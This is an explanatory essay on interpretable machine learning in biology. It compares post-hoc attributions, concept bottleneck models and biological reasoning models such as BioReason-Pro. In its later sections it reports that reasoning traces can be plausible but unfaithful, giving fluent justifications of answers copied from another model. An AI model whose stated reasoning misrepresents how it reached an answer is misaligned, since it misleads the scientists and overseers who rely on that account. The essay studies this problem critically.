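# Do transparent reasoning models show why they decide, or only explain afterwards?

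## What a transparent model is and what it would mean to see its reasons

Most machine-learning models give a prediction without a reason. A deep neural network turns its input into an output using millions or billions of numerical settings, and a person who reads those settings learns almost nothing about why the network produced that output. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least the early 1990s. Some fit an explanation to a model after it has been trained. Others change the model itself so that it produces its prediction alongside, or through, parts a person can read: named concepts, artificial neurons wired to match known biology, or reasoning in ordinary sentences. A transparent reasoning model is a model with readable parts like these.

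Biology has become a main testing ground for such models. Biologists have agreed names for many parts and processes, which designers can build into a model. Biological research also usually aims to understand a mechanism, which a correct prediction does not supply, as Sidak, Schwarzerová and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*.

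Suppose a biologist has sequenced the genome of a soil bacterium. Annotation software has marked one of its genes as coding for a "hypothetical protein", a common label for bacterial proteins that, roughly, nobody has studied. She gives the protein's sequence to a model, which classifies it as DNA-binding. A laboratory experiment could check this, but it would take time and money, so she first wants to know why the model gave that output.

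### The biology behind the question

A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, often a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends on that shape. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue.

About a tenth of human proteins can bind DNA, according to *Challenges in Applying DNA-Binding Protein Predictors to Biological Research* (Cowgill, Strazza and colleagues, 2025). Cells use such proteins to copy and repair DNA and to switch genes on and off. LacI, a well-studied example from the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, binds next to the genes for using lactose and keeps them off when there is no lactose. It binds the DNA with a helix-turn-helix, two short coils joined by a bend. The second coil fits into the major groove, the wider of the double helix's two grooves, and binds to a particular DNA sequence there.

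Parts like this recur across thousands of proteins. InterPro, a public database that sorts proteins into families of common descent and marks the domains and important sites within them, defines a protein domain as "a distinct functional, structural or sequence unit". One protein may contain several domains. InterPro relies on signatures, which are predictive models that detect sequence patterns typical of a family or domain. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024) report in *InterPro* that about four in five of the 246 million sequences in UniProtKB, the standard protein archive, match at least one signature.

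A match to a protein family is a good hint about function, but it can mislead. Most members of the basic helix-loop-helix family bind DNA through a short stretch of amino acids next to the helix-loop-helix. Some members have different amino acids at the key positions and cannot bind DNA, although they still pair with relatives that can. A biologist who knew only the family would wrongly expect those proteins to bind DNA.

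Biologists record what a protein does using the Gene Ontology (GO), a controlled vocabulary of nearly 40,000 terms. Each term is a standard label for what a gene product does, which process it serves or where in the cell it acts. The terms form a hierarchy. For example, "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a subtype of "transcription regulator activity" (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*). Linking a term to a gene product makes an annotation, and every annotation rests on evidence, which may be an experiment or something less direct. Fewer than 0.1% of the more than 250 million sequences in UniProt have an experimental annotation, according to *BioReason-Pro*, the announcement of a new protein model by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation. This shortage creates demand for models that predict the terms. The output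 our biologist received, "DNA binding" (GO:0003677), is one of these terms.

InterPro's curators also attach GO terms to their entries, and those terms apply to every protein that matches an entry. A model that receives InterPro annotations as part of its input may therefore have most of the answer before it processes the sequence.

The sequence itself usually reaches a model as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sequence, protein or cell. A protein language model learns to produce embeddings by predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence from the rest. After training on enough sequences, it gives each amino acid its own long list of numbers, and biologically similar proteins have similar lists. *A descriptor-free machine learning framework to improve antigen discovery for bacterial pathogens* cautions that the individual numbers do not correspond to properties that anyone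 fixed in advance. For example, nobody can read a protein's charge from the four-hundredth number. ESM3 produces embeddings of this kind for proteins, and Evo 2 produces them for DNA.

### Three answers the biologist might get

The biologist might get a score for each amino acid. A separate procedure computes it by blanking out the residues one at a time, rerunning the model and recording how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this method and several others, including fitting a simple model that copies the complicated one's behaviour around a single input. The biologist sees a strip of sequence with some residues coloured in. In *BioReason-Pro*, Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues produced such strips for GO-GPT, a model that generates GO terms, by extracting the attention (an internal weighting of the input)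 that the model placed on each residue when it generated GO:0003677.

Scores like these form a feature attribution, a type of post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a trained model's prediction. The model that needs such an explanation is usually a black box, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret.

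Another design, the concept bottleneck model, would give her a named component that the model computed with. Such a model first estimates a few quantities that biologists chose, such as "contains a helix-turn-helix" and "has a positively charged surface", and then computes its answer from them. She can read the value of each concept and change one to see how the answer changes. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, built a protein model with a layer in which each neuron stands for one of 718 concepts, including molecular functions. The last step is a weighted sum, so a concept's contribution to the output is its value multiplied by its weight. Their model fills in amino acids and does not assign GO terms, but the explanation takes the same form.

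The model might also answer in sentences. A biological reasoning model is a language model trained to reason in text about DNA, protein or cell data it is given, and the step-by-step text it writes before its answer is its reasoning trace. Arc Institute gives the example of a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. The user gets a paragraph, rather than just the word "kinase", that locates the kinase domain, mentions a second domain typical of signalling, and concludes with the protein's likely role and place in the cell. For the soil bacterium's protein, a trace might read like a colleague's explanation: the first part of the chain forms a helix-turn-helix; its second helix suits the major groove of DNA; the organism is a bacterium; the protein therefore probably regulates a gene. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call this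 externalized reasoning, meaning intermediate steps that an observer can inspect, check or reuse.

BioReason-Pro, the reasoning model in Arc Institute's announcement, receives the protein's ESM3 embedding, the name of the organism, the InterPro domains, known interactions with other proteins, and a list of likely GO terms from GO-GPT. Any of these inputs could have contributed to the sentence about the helix-turn-helix.

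The word "transparent" can be misleading here. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reserves "transparency" for models whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible. A trace written by a network with billions of settings falls well short of that, as does a layer of named concepts on top of a large network. "Transparent reasoning model" describes how a model was built. We need separate terms to describe whether its readable parts are the reason for its output.

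### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the model's output. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction is older than Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), but most later work uses their version of it. They complained that researchers repeatedly confused the two.

An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. The earlier trace about the helix-turn-helix could be right that the motif is present and binds DNA, even if the model simply copied "DNA binding" from GO-GPT's list. The trace would then be true of the protein and persuasive to any expert, but false as an account of the model. This would mislead the biologist the first time GO-GPT guessed wrong, because the model would copy the wrong guess and could write an equally fluent paragraph supporting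 it. The trace and the answer can even visibly disagree. *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt deliberately mixed the records of two proteins. BioReason-Pro's trace named a DNA-recognition module, but its final set of GO terms included none for DNA binding.

Post-hoc explanations carry the same risk. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model that did use race could reproduce most of the predictions. It would yield the explanation that a person is high-risk because they are black, which misdescribes the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg use the same setting to argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation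 may be the worst case, since a judge who believes it will act on it.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong to an expert. DNABIND, a 2006 program that Cowgill and colleagues describe, classifies proteins using the proportions of five amino acids, the uneven spread of certain residues through the structure, and the dipole moment, which measures how far apart a protein's positive and negative charges sit. If DNABIND had classified the soil bacterium's protein, a faithful explanation would be a short list of percentages and a figure for charge separation, with no mention of a motif or groove. That explanation would have some physical basis, since DNA is negatively charged and two of the five amino acids, arginine and lysine, are positively charged. But few molecular biologists would cite a protein's alanine content as a reason for classifying it, so an expert would probably mark the explanation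 down even though it gave the actual reason for the output.

The mismatch is greater when the model is wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction ought to contain bad reasoning, and this is when users most need to see the model's reasoning. But experts who reward sensible-sounding explanations will penalise such explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore say that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. They argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

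Researchers can test faithfulness with an intervention, which means changing one input or internal part of the model while holding the rest fixed to see whether the output changes. The biologist can do this for each of her three answers. She can replace the highly scored residues, set the helix-turn-helix concept to zero, or swap in the embedding of an unrelated protein while leaving the text of the prompt alone. If the model's answer changes, whatever she altered played some part in producing it.

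A result is harder to interpret when altering an input leaves the answer unchanged. The inputs to a biological reasoning model overlap, and Fang and colleagues list possible explanations for the lack of effect: another input carried the same information, the altered input never held anything useful, or the model failed to use useful information that it had. One intervention is often not enough to distinguish these explanations.

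Rudin, like Jacovi and Goldberg, holds that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be inaccurate somewhere because it simplifies. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model redundant, and that any other explanation will mislead someone. She concludes that nobody should rely on explained black boxes where the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that it is more useful to test whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. They add that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that needs testing, so built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their position seems the safer starting point, if only because those tests could still show that Rudin is right to prefer inherently interpretable models.

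### Three questions inside "real insight"

People who praise a model for offering real insight may mean quite different things. Sidak and colleagues found that people use "interpretability" to mean how much one can learn from data with a model's help, how well one understands the model, or any extra information that supports a prediction. It helps to treat these as separate questions.

Faithfulness concerns what caused the model to produce a given output. Intervening on the model can provide evidence about this, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the model's biology is correct.

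**Does the account help a person predict or correct the model?** This is part of what Sun calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals. One test is to show people an input and its explanation and ask them to guess the output. An explanation that suits one purpose may be useless for another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes that human explanations serve, including learning, checking that the explainer has understood, assigning blame and persuasion.

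An explanation can help users without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Our biologist could benefit in the same way from software that highlighted tidy motifs beside its good predictions and scattered residues beside its bad ones. A complete printout of a network's settings, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful but would help nobody.

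**Is the account true of the biology?** Rudin and *Beyond Explainable AI* both warn that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) give the reason in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model approximates a natural phenomenon, and an explanation approximates the model. Researchers check the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens in nature, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect scores on both would not establish the mechanism.

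Suppose most DNA-binding proteins in the training data also have a long flexible tail that plays no part in gripping DNA. A model could learn to detect the tail and predict very well. A faithful explanation would then highlight the tail, and the biologist could use it to foresee the model's errors on tailless proteins. But she would be wrong to conclude that the tail binds DNA. To check, she would have to cut the tail off the actual protein and see whether it still bound, which would test the protein, not the model. The trace that followed a copied GO term has the opposite problem, because its biology is sound but it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

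Researchers disagree about which kind of model can best provide these answers. Rudin and others who favour built-in explanation think the parts a person reads should be the parts that compute the answer. The builders of biological reasoning models say a written chain of reasoning gives scientists steps they can examine and dispute before paying for an experiment. Defenders of post-hoc explanation recommend training the most accurate model available, explaining it afterwards, and believing the explanation only as far as tests of its faithfulness allow.

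## The case for building the explanation into the model

Rudin argues that an explanation that fully matched a black box would make the black box redundant, and that any other explanation is wrong in some cases, usually without users being able to tell which. If a simple model used as an explanation agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the black box in the other 10%, and a doctor does not know which group her patient falls into.

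Rudin proposes using a single model, constrained so that a person can follow it. The explanation is then faithful because it is the model's own calculation. This argument is hard to fault when the model is small enough to read in full, but it is less obvious that such a model can predict as well as a black box.

### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Suppose L(f) is the error of a model f, and L* is the lowest error that any model has reached on the data. The Rashomon set contains every model for which

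L(f) ≤ L* + δ

where δ is a small margin that the researcher chooses. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

Rudin argues that finite data are not enough to identify one best model, so there is often a large set of models that perform about equally well. If the set is large and its members make different predictions, it probably includes some that a simpler function could approximate closely, and therefore a simple model too. She suspects that large sets are common because methods with very different forms, such as random forests and neural networks, often perform about equally well on the same data. This does not guarantee a readable model for any given problem. If only one kind of model does well, the set may contain none that a person could follow.

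Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with three rules that a learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
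- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise the rules predict no arrest. On the Florida data, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false alarms. But COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if published. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin also cites studies, however, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well.

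Finding a short list of rules takes work. The algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computation and expert time than black boxes, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious.

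### Adding up readable curves

Rule lists suit yes-or-no facts. For measurements, a common choice is the generalised additive model, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, list with linear models and decision trees as interpretable by design. It computes a score

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each x is one input feature, each f is a curve learned from the data, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, the logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

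p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive or negative scores bring it close to 1 or 0.

An additive model could use the same features as DNABIND, the program that classifies proteins by their amino-acid proportions and charge. One curve might rise with the proportion of arginine and then level off, and another might rise with charge separation. To explain the result for one protein, our biologist would read the height of each curve at that protein's value and add up the heights. Nothing else goes into the prediction. In a linear model, all the curves are straight lines. In a neural additive model, a separate small network draws each curve.

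The drawback is that one feature's effect can't depend on another feature. If charge mattered only in proteins with the right shape, no sum of separate curves could express that. In *MonoNet*, Nguyen, Moreno and colleagues (2023) argue that this constraint may hurt performance on complex tasks. There may be no loss on simpler data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the interpretable models and the explained black boxes performed equally well.

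### Predicting through named concepts

An additive model needs inputs that mean something on their own. A credit history has them, but a microscope image doesn't, since nobody could make use of a curve for the brightness of one pixel. A concept bottleneck model gets round this by first turning the image into quantities with names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. Their model has two stages:

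ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, takes the input x and predicts a list of concepts ĉ. The second, f, takes only those concepts and predicts the answer ŷ. Usually g is a deep network that nobody can read, while f is much smaller, so a user can follow the model only from the concepts onward. For example, the user can see that the model detected a bone spur and how that affected the answer, but not how it detected the spur.

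Developers need training examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. They can train the two stages separately, or together by minimising

(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts)

As λ approaches zero, the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a narrow layer in the middle.

Suppose a model decides whether a white blood cell is a granulocyte, a type of cell that typically has a lobed nucleus and visible granules. For one image, the first stage gives "lobed nucleus" a value of 0.9 and "granules" a value of 0.2. The second stage computes

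s = 2 × (lobed nucleus) + 3 × (granules) − 2.5

which comes to 1.8 + 0.6 − 2.5 = −0.1, or a probability of about 0.48. A haematologist looks at the image and sees granules that the first stage missed because the stain was faint. She changes that concept to 1. The score becomes 1.8 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.3, and the probability rises to about 0.91.

Her correction is an intervention on the model, because she changed one internal quantity and held the other fixed. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the raw input to toggle it. With only a feature attribution, she would have a score for each pixel but no way to enter the fact that this cell has granules. She would have to paint them into the picture, which might also change the cell's texture or apparent size.

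Displaying concepts beside the prediction isn't enough either. If a network had separate outputs for the concepts and the diagnosis, changing "granules" in the concept output wouldn't change the diagnosis. Another option is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a finished network's internal values. When Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, the probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models did, with an average error of 0.68 against 0.53. They add that even an accurate probe wouldn't show how to change the network's internal values to alter that concept alone.

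They then tested corrections on the X-ray task, in which the model uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's recorded readings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model during the test, so it shows that correct information can reduce error, but not whether doctors would supply that information in practice. In one version, which gave the concepts too little weight in training, supplying the true values slightly increased the error. Putting a concept on the path to the answer is therefore not enough, and one danger is leakage, where a concept carries information that its name does not describe.

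### A language model with concepts inside

Those experiments, from 2020, used ten concepts for the X-rays and 112 for a second task, identifying birds. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the design on a much larger scale in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion adjustable settings, on text that an automated system had labelled with more than 33,000 concepts.

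A language model normally turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h, and uses it to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Steerling-8B first splits that list into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is the sum of the contributions from named concepts, and u is the sum from "unknown" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, r, is whatever remains. Since the last step is linear, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

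score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + r·W(y)

where W(y) is the list of weights for that token. The first term divides further into one number for each named concept. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts at a time, which keeps the list short enough to inspect.

This sum is always exact because the residual, r, is defined as the remainder, so exactness alone means little. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual would make the decomposition correct but useless. During training, they therefore add penalties that encourage the model to base its predictions on the concepts, and randomly drop the residual so the model learns not to rely on it.

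They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement. The attribution must predict how much the output will change under an intervention, before anyone runs it. If Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ is the predicted one, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some stated tolerance ξ. The granulocyte model passes with no error at all: raising "granules" from 0.2 to 1 should add 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the score, and the score does go from −0.1 to 2.3.

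The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the kind of change the intervention makes. If a model did not encounter blanks in training, blanking out a word may change its output because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what the word contributed. Steerling-8B is trained to restore masked tokens, so an input with a masked word is familiar to it. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does nothing to ensure either condition, so post-hoc methods cannot rely on them.

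They also require that in an "inherently interpretable" model the concepts take part in the computation, have accurate labels, and together account for a stated share of the output. They don't claim that people can understand the whole network. The layers that set how active each concept is remain as opaque as in any other language model.

The researchers' own difficulties show why validity matters. After the main training run, they tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal values. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they steered, and the text got worse. They concluded that training had never included such changes, so they added short phases that did. With these phases, text quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14 on a two-point scale, as judged by another language model. The presence of the intended concept rose only from 1.21 to 1.24.

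After further training, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the size of the contributions to each token's score. That figure counts named and unknown concepts together, so a user can't tell from it how much of an answer she could trace to concepts that people labeled in advance.

Madsen and colleagues also use the Rashomon set to argue against post-hoc explanation. If many models are equally accurate, training picks one more or less arbitrarily, and even a perfect explanation describes only that one. Another training run might yield an equally good model with a contradictory explanation. Fixing the concepts beforehand at least gives the explanations from every run the same vocabulary, although the concepts' weights can still differ.

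### How a readable network revealed new features of RNA splicing

The best biological example is a much smaller network, which its designers used to discover something new to them. When a cell uses a gene, it first makes an RNA copy. Then, in a process called splicing, it cuts out some stretches, called introns, and joins the rest, called exons. Sometimes the cell also leaves out an exon, which can change the resulting protein. The exon's own sequence affects whether this happens, and changing a single letter can make a large difference.

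In *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023) set out to learn the rules of RNA splicing. They first built more than 300,000 artificial genes, each with three exons, that differed only in the middle exon, a random sequence of 70 letters. They put these genes into human HeLa cells, a standard laboratory line, and measured how often the cells kept the middle exon. This design removed two complications that make the effect of any one feature hard to isolate in natural exons, which have different neighbours and also have to encode proteins.

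Their network scans the exon with small pattern detectors called filters. The short ones cover six letters, about the length of the sites that splicing proteins were known to recognise. The long ones cover 30 letters and also receive a prediction of how the RNA folds. Half of the filters can only favour keeping the exon and half can only favour skipping it. The network adds up the strengths on each side and computes

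share kept = T(total inclusion strength − total skipping strength)

where T is a learned function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. For any exon, a researcher can draw the two totals as stacked bars and see which filters tipped the balance.

This is close to an additive model, except that the network learns its own features. Liao and colleagues fixed the lengths of the filters but not their patterns, so they had to work out afterwards what each filter detected. They did part of this with a post-hoc method that showed how much each letter contributed to a filter's strength. But they did not have to infer how the filters combined to give a prediction.

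Most of the filters matched known biology. Inclusion filters picked out binding sites for SR proteins, which promote inclusion, and skipping filters picked out sites for hnRNP proteins, which promote skipping. Two strong skipping filters matched nothing familiar: one detected short stem loops, hairpins that form where the RNA folds back and pairs with itself, and the other detected long stretches with few Gs, a feature Liao and colleagues had not found described anywhere.

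They tested both in cells. For the stem loop, they took an exon that cells nearly always skipped. Changing a single letter on either side of the stem broke the pairing, and cells then kept the exon much more often. When they made both changes together, the two new letters could pair with each other, and cells went back to skipping the exon. The sequence now differed from the original by two letters but had the same shape, which is good evidence that the shape causes the skipping. Four more exons showed the same pattern.

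For the second feature, Liao and colleagues changed one C to a G in the middle of a G-poor stretch. The cells then kept the exon more often, and the same kind of change had the same effect in three other exons. The researchers also checked that the laboratory equipment was not failing to read G-poor sequences. Such a failure would have lowered the count of kept exons without raising the count of skipped ones, but both counts had changed.

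The network's design helped with these experiments as well as with the discovery. Because the researchers could see every filter's strength, they could choose mutations that would alter one filter and barely disturb the others, which made the results much easier to interpret. However, nobody knows yet how either feature causes skipping, and the researchers trained the network on data from a single cell line. Liao and colleagues also did not test whether a post-hoc method applied to a black box would have found the same two features, so the study shows that a readable model can lead to a discovery, but not that this discovery required one.

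### What readability costs in accuracy

The splicing network predicted about as well as two black-box networks trained on the same data. This is a counterexample to the claim, made by critics of built-in explanation, that constraining a model makes it less accurate, though other results are less encouraging.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer built-in explanations in principle, but their own network, MonoNet, was much less accurate than a standard one on some medical images. MonoNet leaves its early layers unconstrained and restricts the later ones so that each high-level feature can either only raise or only lower a given output. It classified 88.1% of blood-cell images correctly, against 95.8% for ResNet18, a standard image network. The two were almost equally accurate on skin images. Nguyen and colleagues also trained decision trees to sort immune cells into 20 types. A tree limited to five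 levels was right 89% of the time. Without a limit, the tree was right 99.6% of the time but grew to 17 levels, and they considered it difficult to interpret even though every step was visible.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data whose features already have a meaning. She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss much of the benefit of a readable model. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and correcting those improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did.

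Her reply is convincing for tables of meaningful measurements but less so for images. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues were slightly better than a standard network at grading knees, with an error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. But their best version was wrong 19.9% of the time when identifying bird species, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

All of that work dates from 2023 or earlier. The most substantial recent evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained pairs of small language models, one with the concept layer and one without, using amounts of computing that varied about a thousandfold. They found that the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed roughly constant as scale increased. Larger models also scored better on their measures of interpretability.

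Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, and four of them were at least eight points ahead of it. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, where five comparable models ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%. The other models used between two and sixteen times as much computing, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the concepts. A fair test would need a second eight-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept layer, and Guide Labs did not report one.

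In one smaller experiment, however, Guide Labs removed the residual so that every prediction had to go through the named and unknown concepts. The model lost enough capability that they put the residual back.

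## The case for models that write out their reasoning

An additive model or a concept bottleneck gives a biologist named features or concepts with numbers attached, whereas biological reasoning models are meant to give her an argument. Their builders complain that a bare label is hard to use even when it is right. Arc Institute points out in its announcement of BioReason-Pro that someone who learns only that a protein is a kinase has little basis for trusting the claim.

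When a trace also names the domains behind that answer, the biologist can look them up and check whether they support the proposed role and whether that role makes sense for the organism. If a step fails, she knows which conclusions to doubt, and if every step holds, she has a specific claim to test in the laboratory.

A written chain of reasoning would be useful to a biologist even if it were unfaithful, because she is checking the biology and not the model. But Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) write in *BioReason* that their model "articulates its decision-making" step by step, so that researchers can scrutinise its logic. This is a claim about faithfulness, and it needs evidence beyond the biology being correct.

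The builders also expect written reasoning to improve predictions, because language models solve many multi-step problems more accurately when they write out the intermediate steps. Arc Institute argues that working out a protein's function is such a problem, since a biologist has to combine its domains, structure, evolutionary history and known interactions.

### How BioReason gets from DNA to a disease

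BioReason, released in 2025, predicts which disease a genetic variant contributes to. It receives two stretches of DNA, a reference and a variant, which average about 4,000 letters and usually differ by only one to three. It also receives a written question that describes the gene and its pathway. The model then works as follows:

1. A DNA model, either Evo 2 or the Nucleotide Transformer, turns each sequence into a series of embeddings, one for every token (here, one or more DNA letters).
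2. A trainable layer multiplies each embedding e by a matrix W, giving e′ = We. This projection makes the embedding the same length as those the language model uses for words.
3. The program places the projected embeddings in front of the question. Apart from some markers, the full input is X = (e′₁, …, e′ₙ, t₁, …, tₘ), where each t is the embedding of a piece of text.
4. Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, generates the trace and then the disease, one token at a time. Each token depends on X and on the tokens before it.

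Training updates the projection and the language model but leaves the DNA model fixed. The projected embeddings don't correspond to any words, so a person can read the question and the trace but not the DNA part of the input.

Fallahpour and colleagues took 1,449 variants and 37 diseases from KEGG, a database of molecular pathways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, wrote an example reasoning trace of about 300 words for each variant. The researchers trained BioReason to imitate these traces, then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They gave an output 2 points if its answer contained the right disease, half a point if the answer had ten words or fewer, and half a point for the correct format, but they did not score the content of the reasoning.

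They tested the models on 290 variants:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 alone | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B alone, with the DNA as ordinary text | 90.0% |
| Evo 2 and Qwen3-4B combined | 95.2% |
| The combination after reinforcement learning | 98.3% |

The combination also did best at separating harmful from harmless variants in protein-coding DNA, with 80.2% correct against 70.1% for Evo 2 and 49.0% for Qwen3-4B. These results support combining a DNA model with a language model, but they don't show that writing a trace helps, because the researchers did not test a combined model that answered the disease question directly. Reinforcement learning added nine correct answers in a single training run.

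Qwen3's 90% score also suggests that much of the answer can be inferred from the gene and pathway in the question. Fang and colleagues later found that shuffling the DNA barely changed BioReason's accuracy.

### BioReason-Pro and the terms it receives from GO-GPT

BioReason-Pro, from March 2026, applies the same design to proteins. ESM3 supplies an embedding for each amino acid, and a small network projects these into a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. Another 200 embeddings summarise the Gene Ontology (GO). Without these 200, the reasoning read much as before, but the model often forgot or confused the identifiers of GO terms.

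The rest of the input, including the InterPro domains and the GO terms that GO-GPT suggests, is text. GO-GPT is a separate network that takes embeddings from an older protein model, ESM2. It generates terms from general to specific, each depending on the ones before it. For a DNA-binding protein, it might produce "binding", then "nucleic acid binding", then "DNA binding". GO-GPT writes no reasoning, and Arc Institute acknowledges that interpreting it takes post-hoc analysis. BioReason-Pro therefore explains an answer that an opaque model has already drafted.

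To see how much the reasoning model adds to that draft, we need the score that both models share. For one protein it is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of predicted terms that are correct and R is the share of correct terms that the model predicted. The weighted version counts rare, specific terms more heavily. On that version, in a single run, GO-GPT scored 0.65. BioReason-Pro scored 0.64 after imitation training and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. InterLabelGO+, an earlier method without written reasoning, scored 0.63.

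The reasoning model therefore improved on its own suggestions by about 0.01. It also held up no better than GO-GPT on unfamiliar proteins. The correlation between a protein's similarity to the training data and the accuracy of its terms was 0.46 for both GO-GPT and the final BioReason-Pro, compared with 0.63 for a baseline that copied terms from the most similar training protein. GO-GPT thus had most of the advantage over copying without any written reasoning.

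BioReason-Pro does produce things GO-GPT can't, including a summary of the protein's function, a proposed mechanism and likely partners. Arc Institute had another language model, GPT-5.1, grade this material against database records. The final version averaged 8.0 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for Prot2Text-v2, which writes descriptions without reasoning. But BioReason-Pro had learned to write from GPT-5, and Arcadia Science reviewers commenting on the preprint asked how the team would address the possible bias. Biologists who rated the outputs also tended to like them.

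### Training on explanations of known answers

A model needs examples to learn to write traces, and no large collection of biologists' step-by-step reasoning exists. Arc Institute therefore used GPT-5 as what it calls a "synthetic expert" to write traces for 130,492 proteins. The traces average more than 1,100 tokens each. For each protein, GPT-5 received the domains, organism, known partners, location in the cell and UniProt description, along with the correct GO terms.

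GPT-5 never had to work out what a protein did, because its instructions already gave the function. It wrote a plausible argument from the evidence to that function. The researchers checked several hundred traces by hand and found no invented facts, which is reassuring about the biology. But the traces are still justifications of known answers, with none of the false starts or rejected alternatives that a biologist's own notes would contain.

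BioReason-Pro then learned to imitate them by minimising

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here yᵢ is the next token of GPT-5's text and X is the full input. The loss falls as BioReason-Pro gives a higher probability to each token that GPT-5 wrote. Training therefore rewards resemblance to GPT-5's text, regardless of how the model computes its output.

This training may also teach BioReason-Pro to defend GO-GPT's guesses, right or wrong, because the terms in GPT-5's prompt were always correct. Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues found that BioReason-Pro's answers matched GO-GPT's in 99.7% of evidence conflicts.

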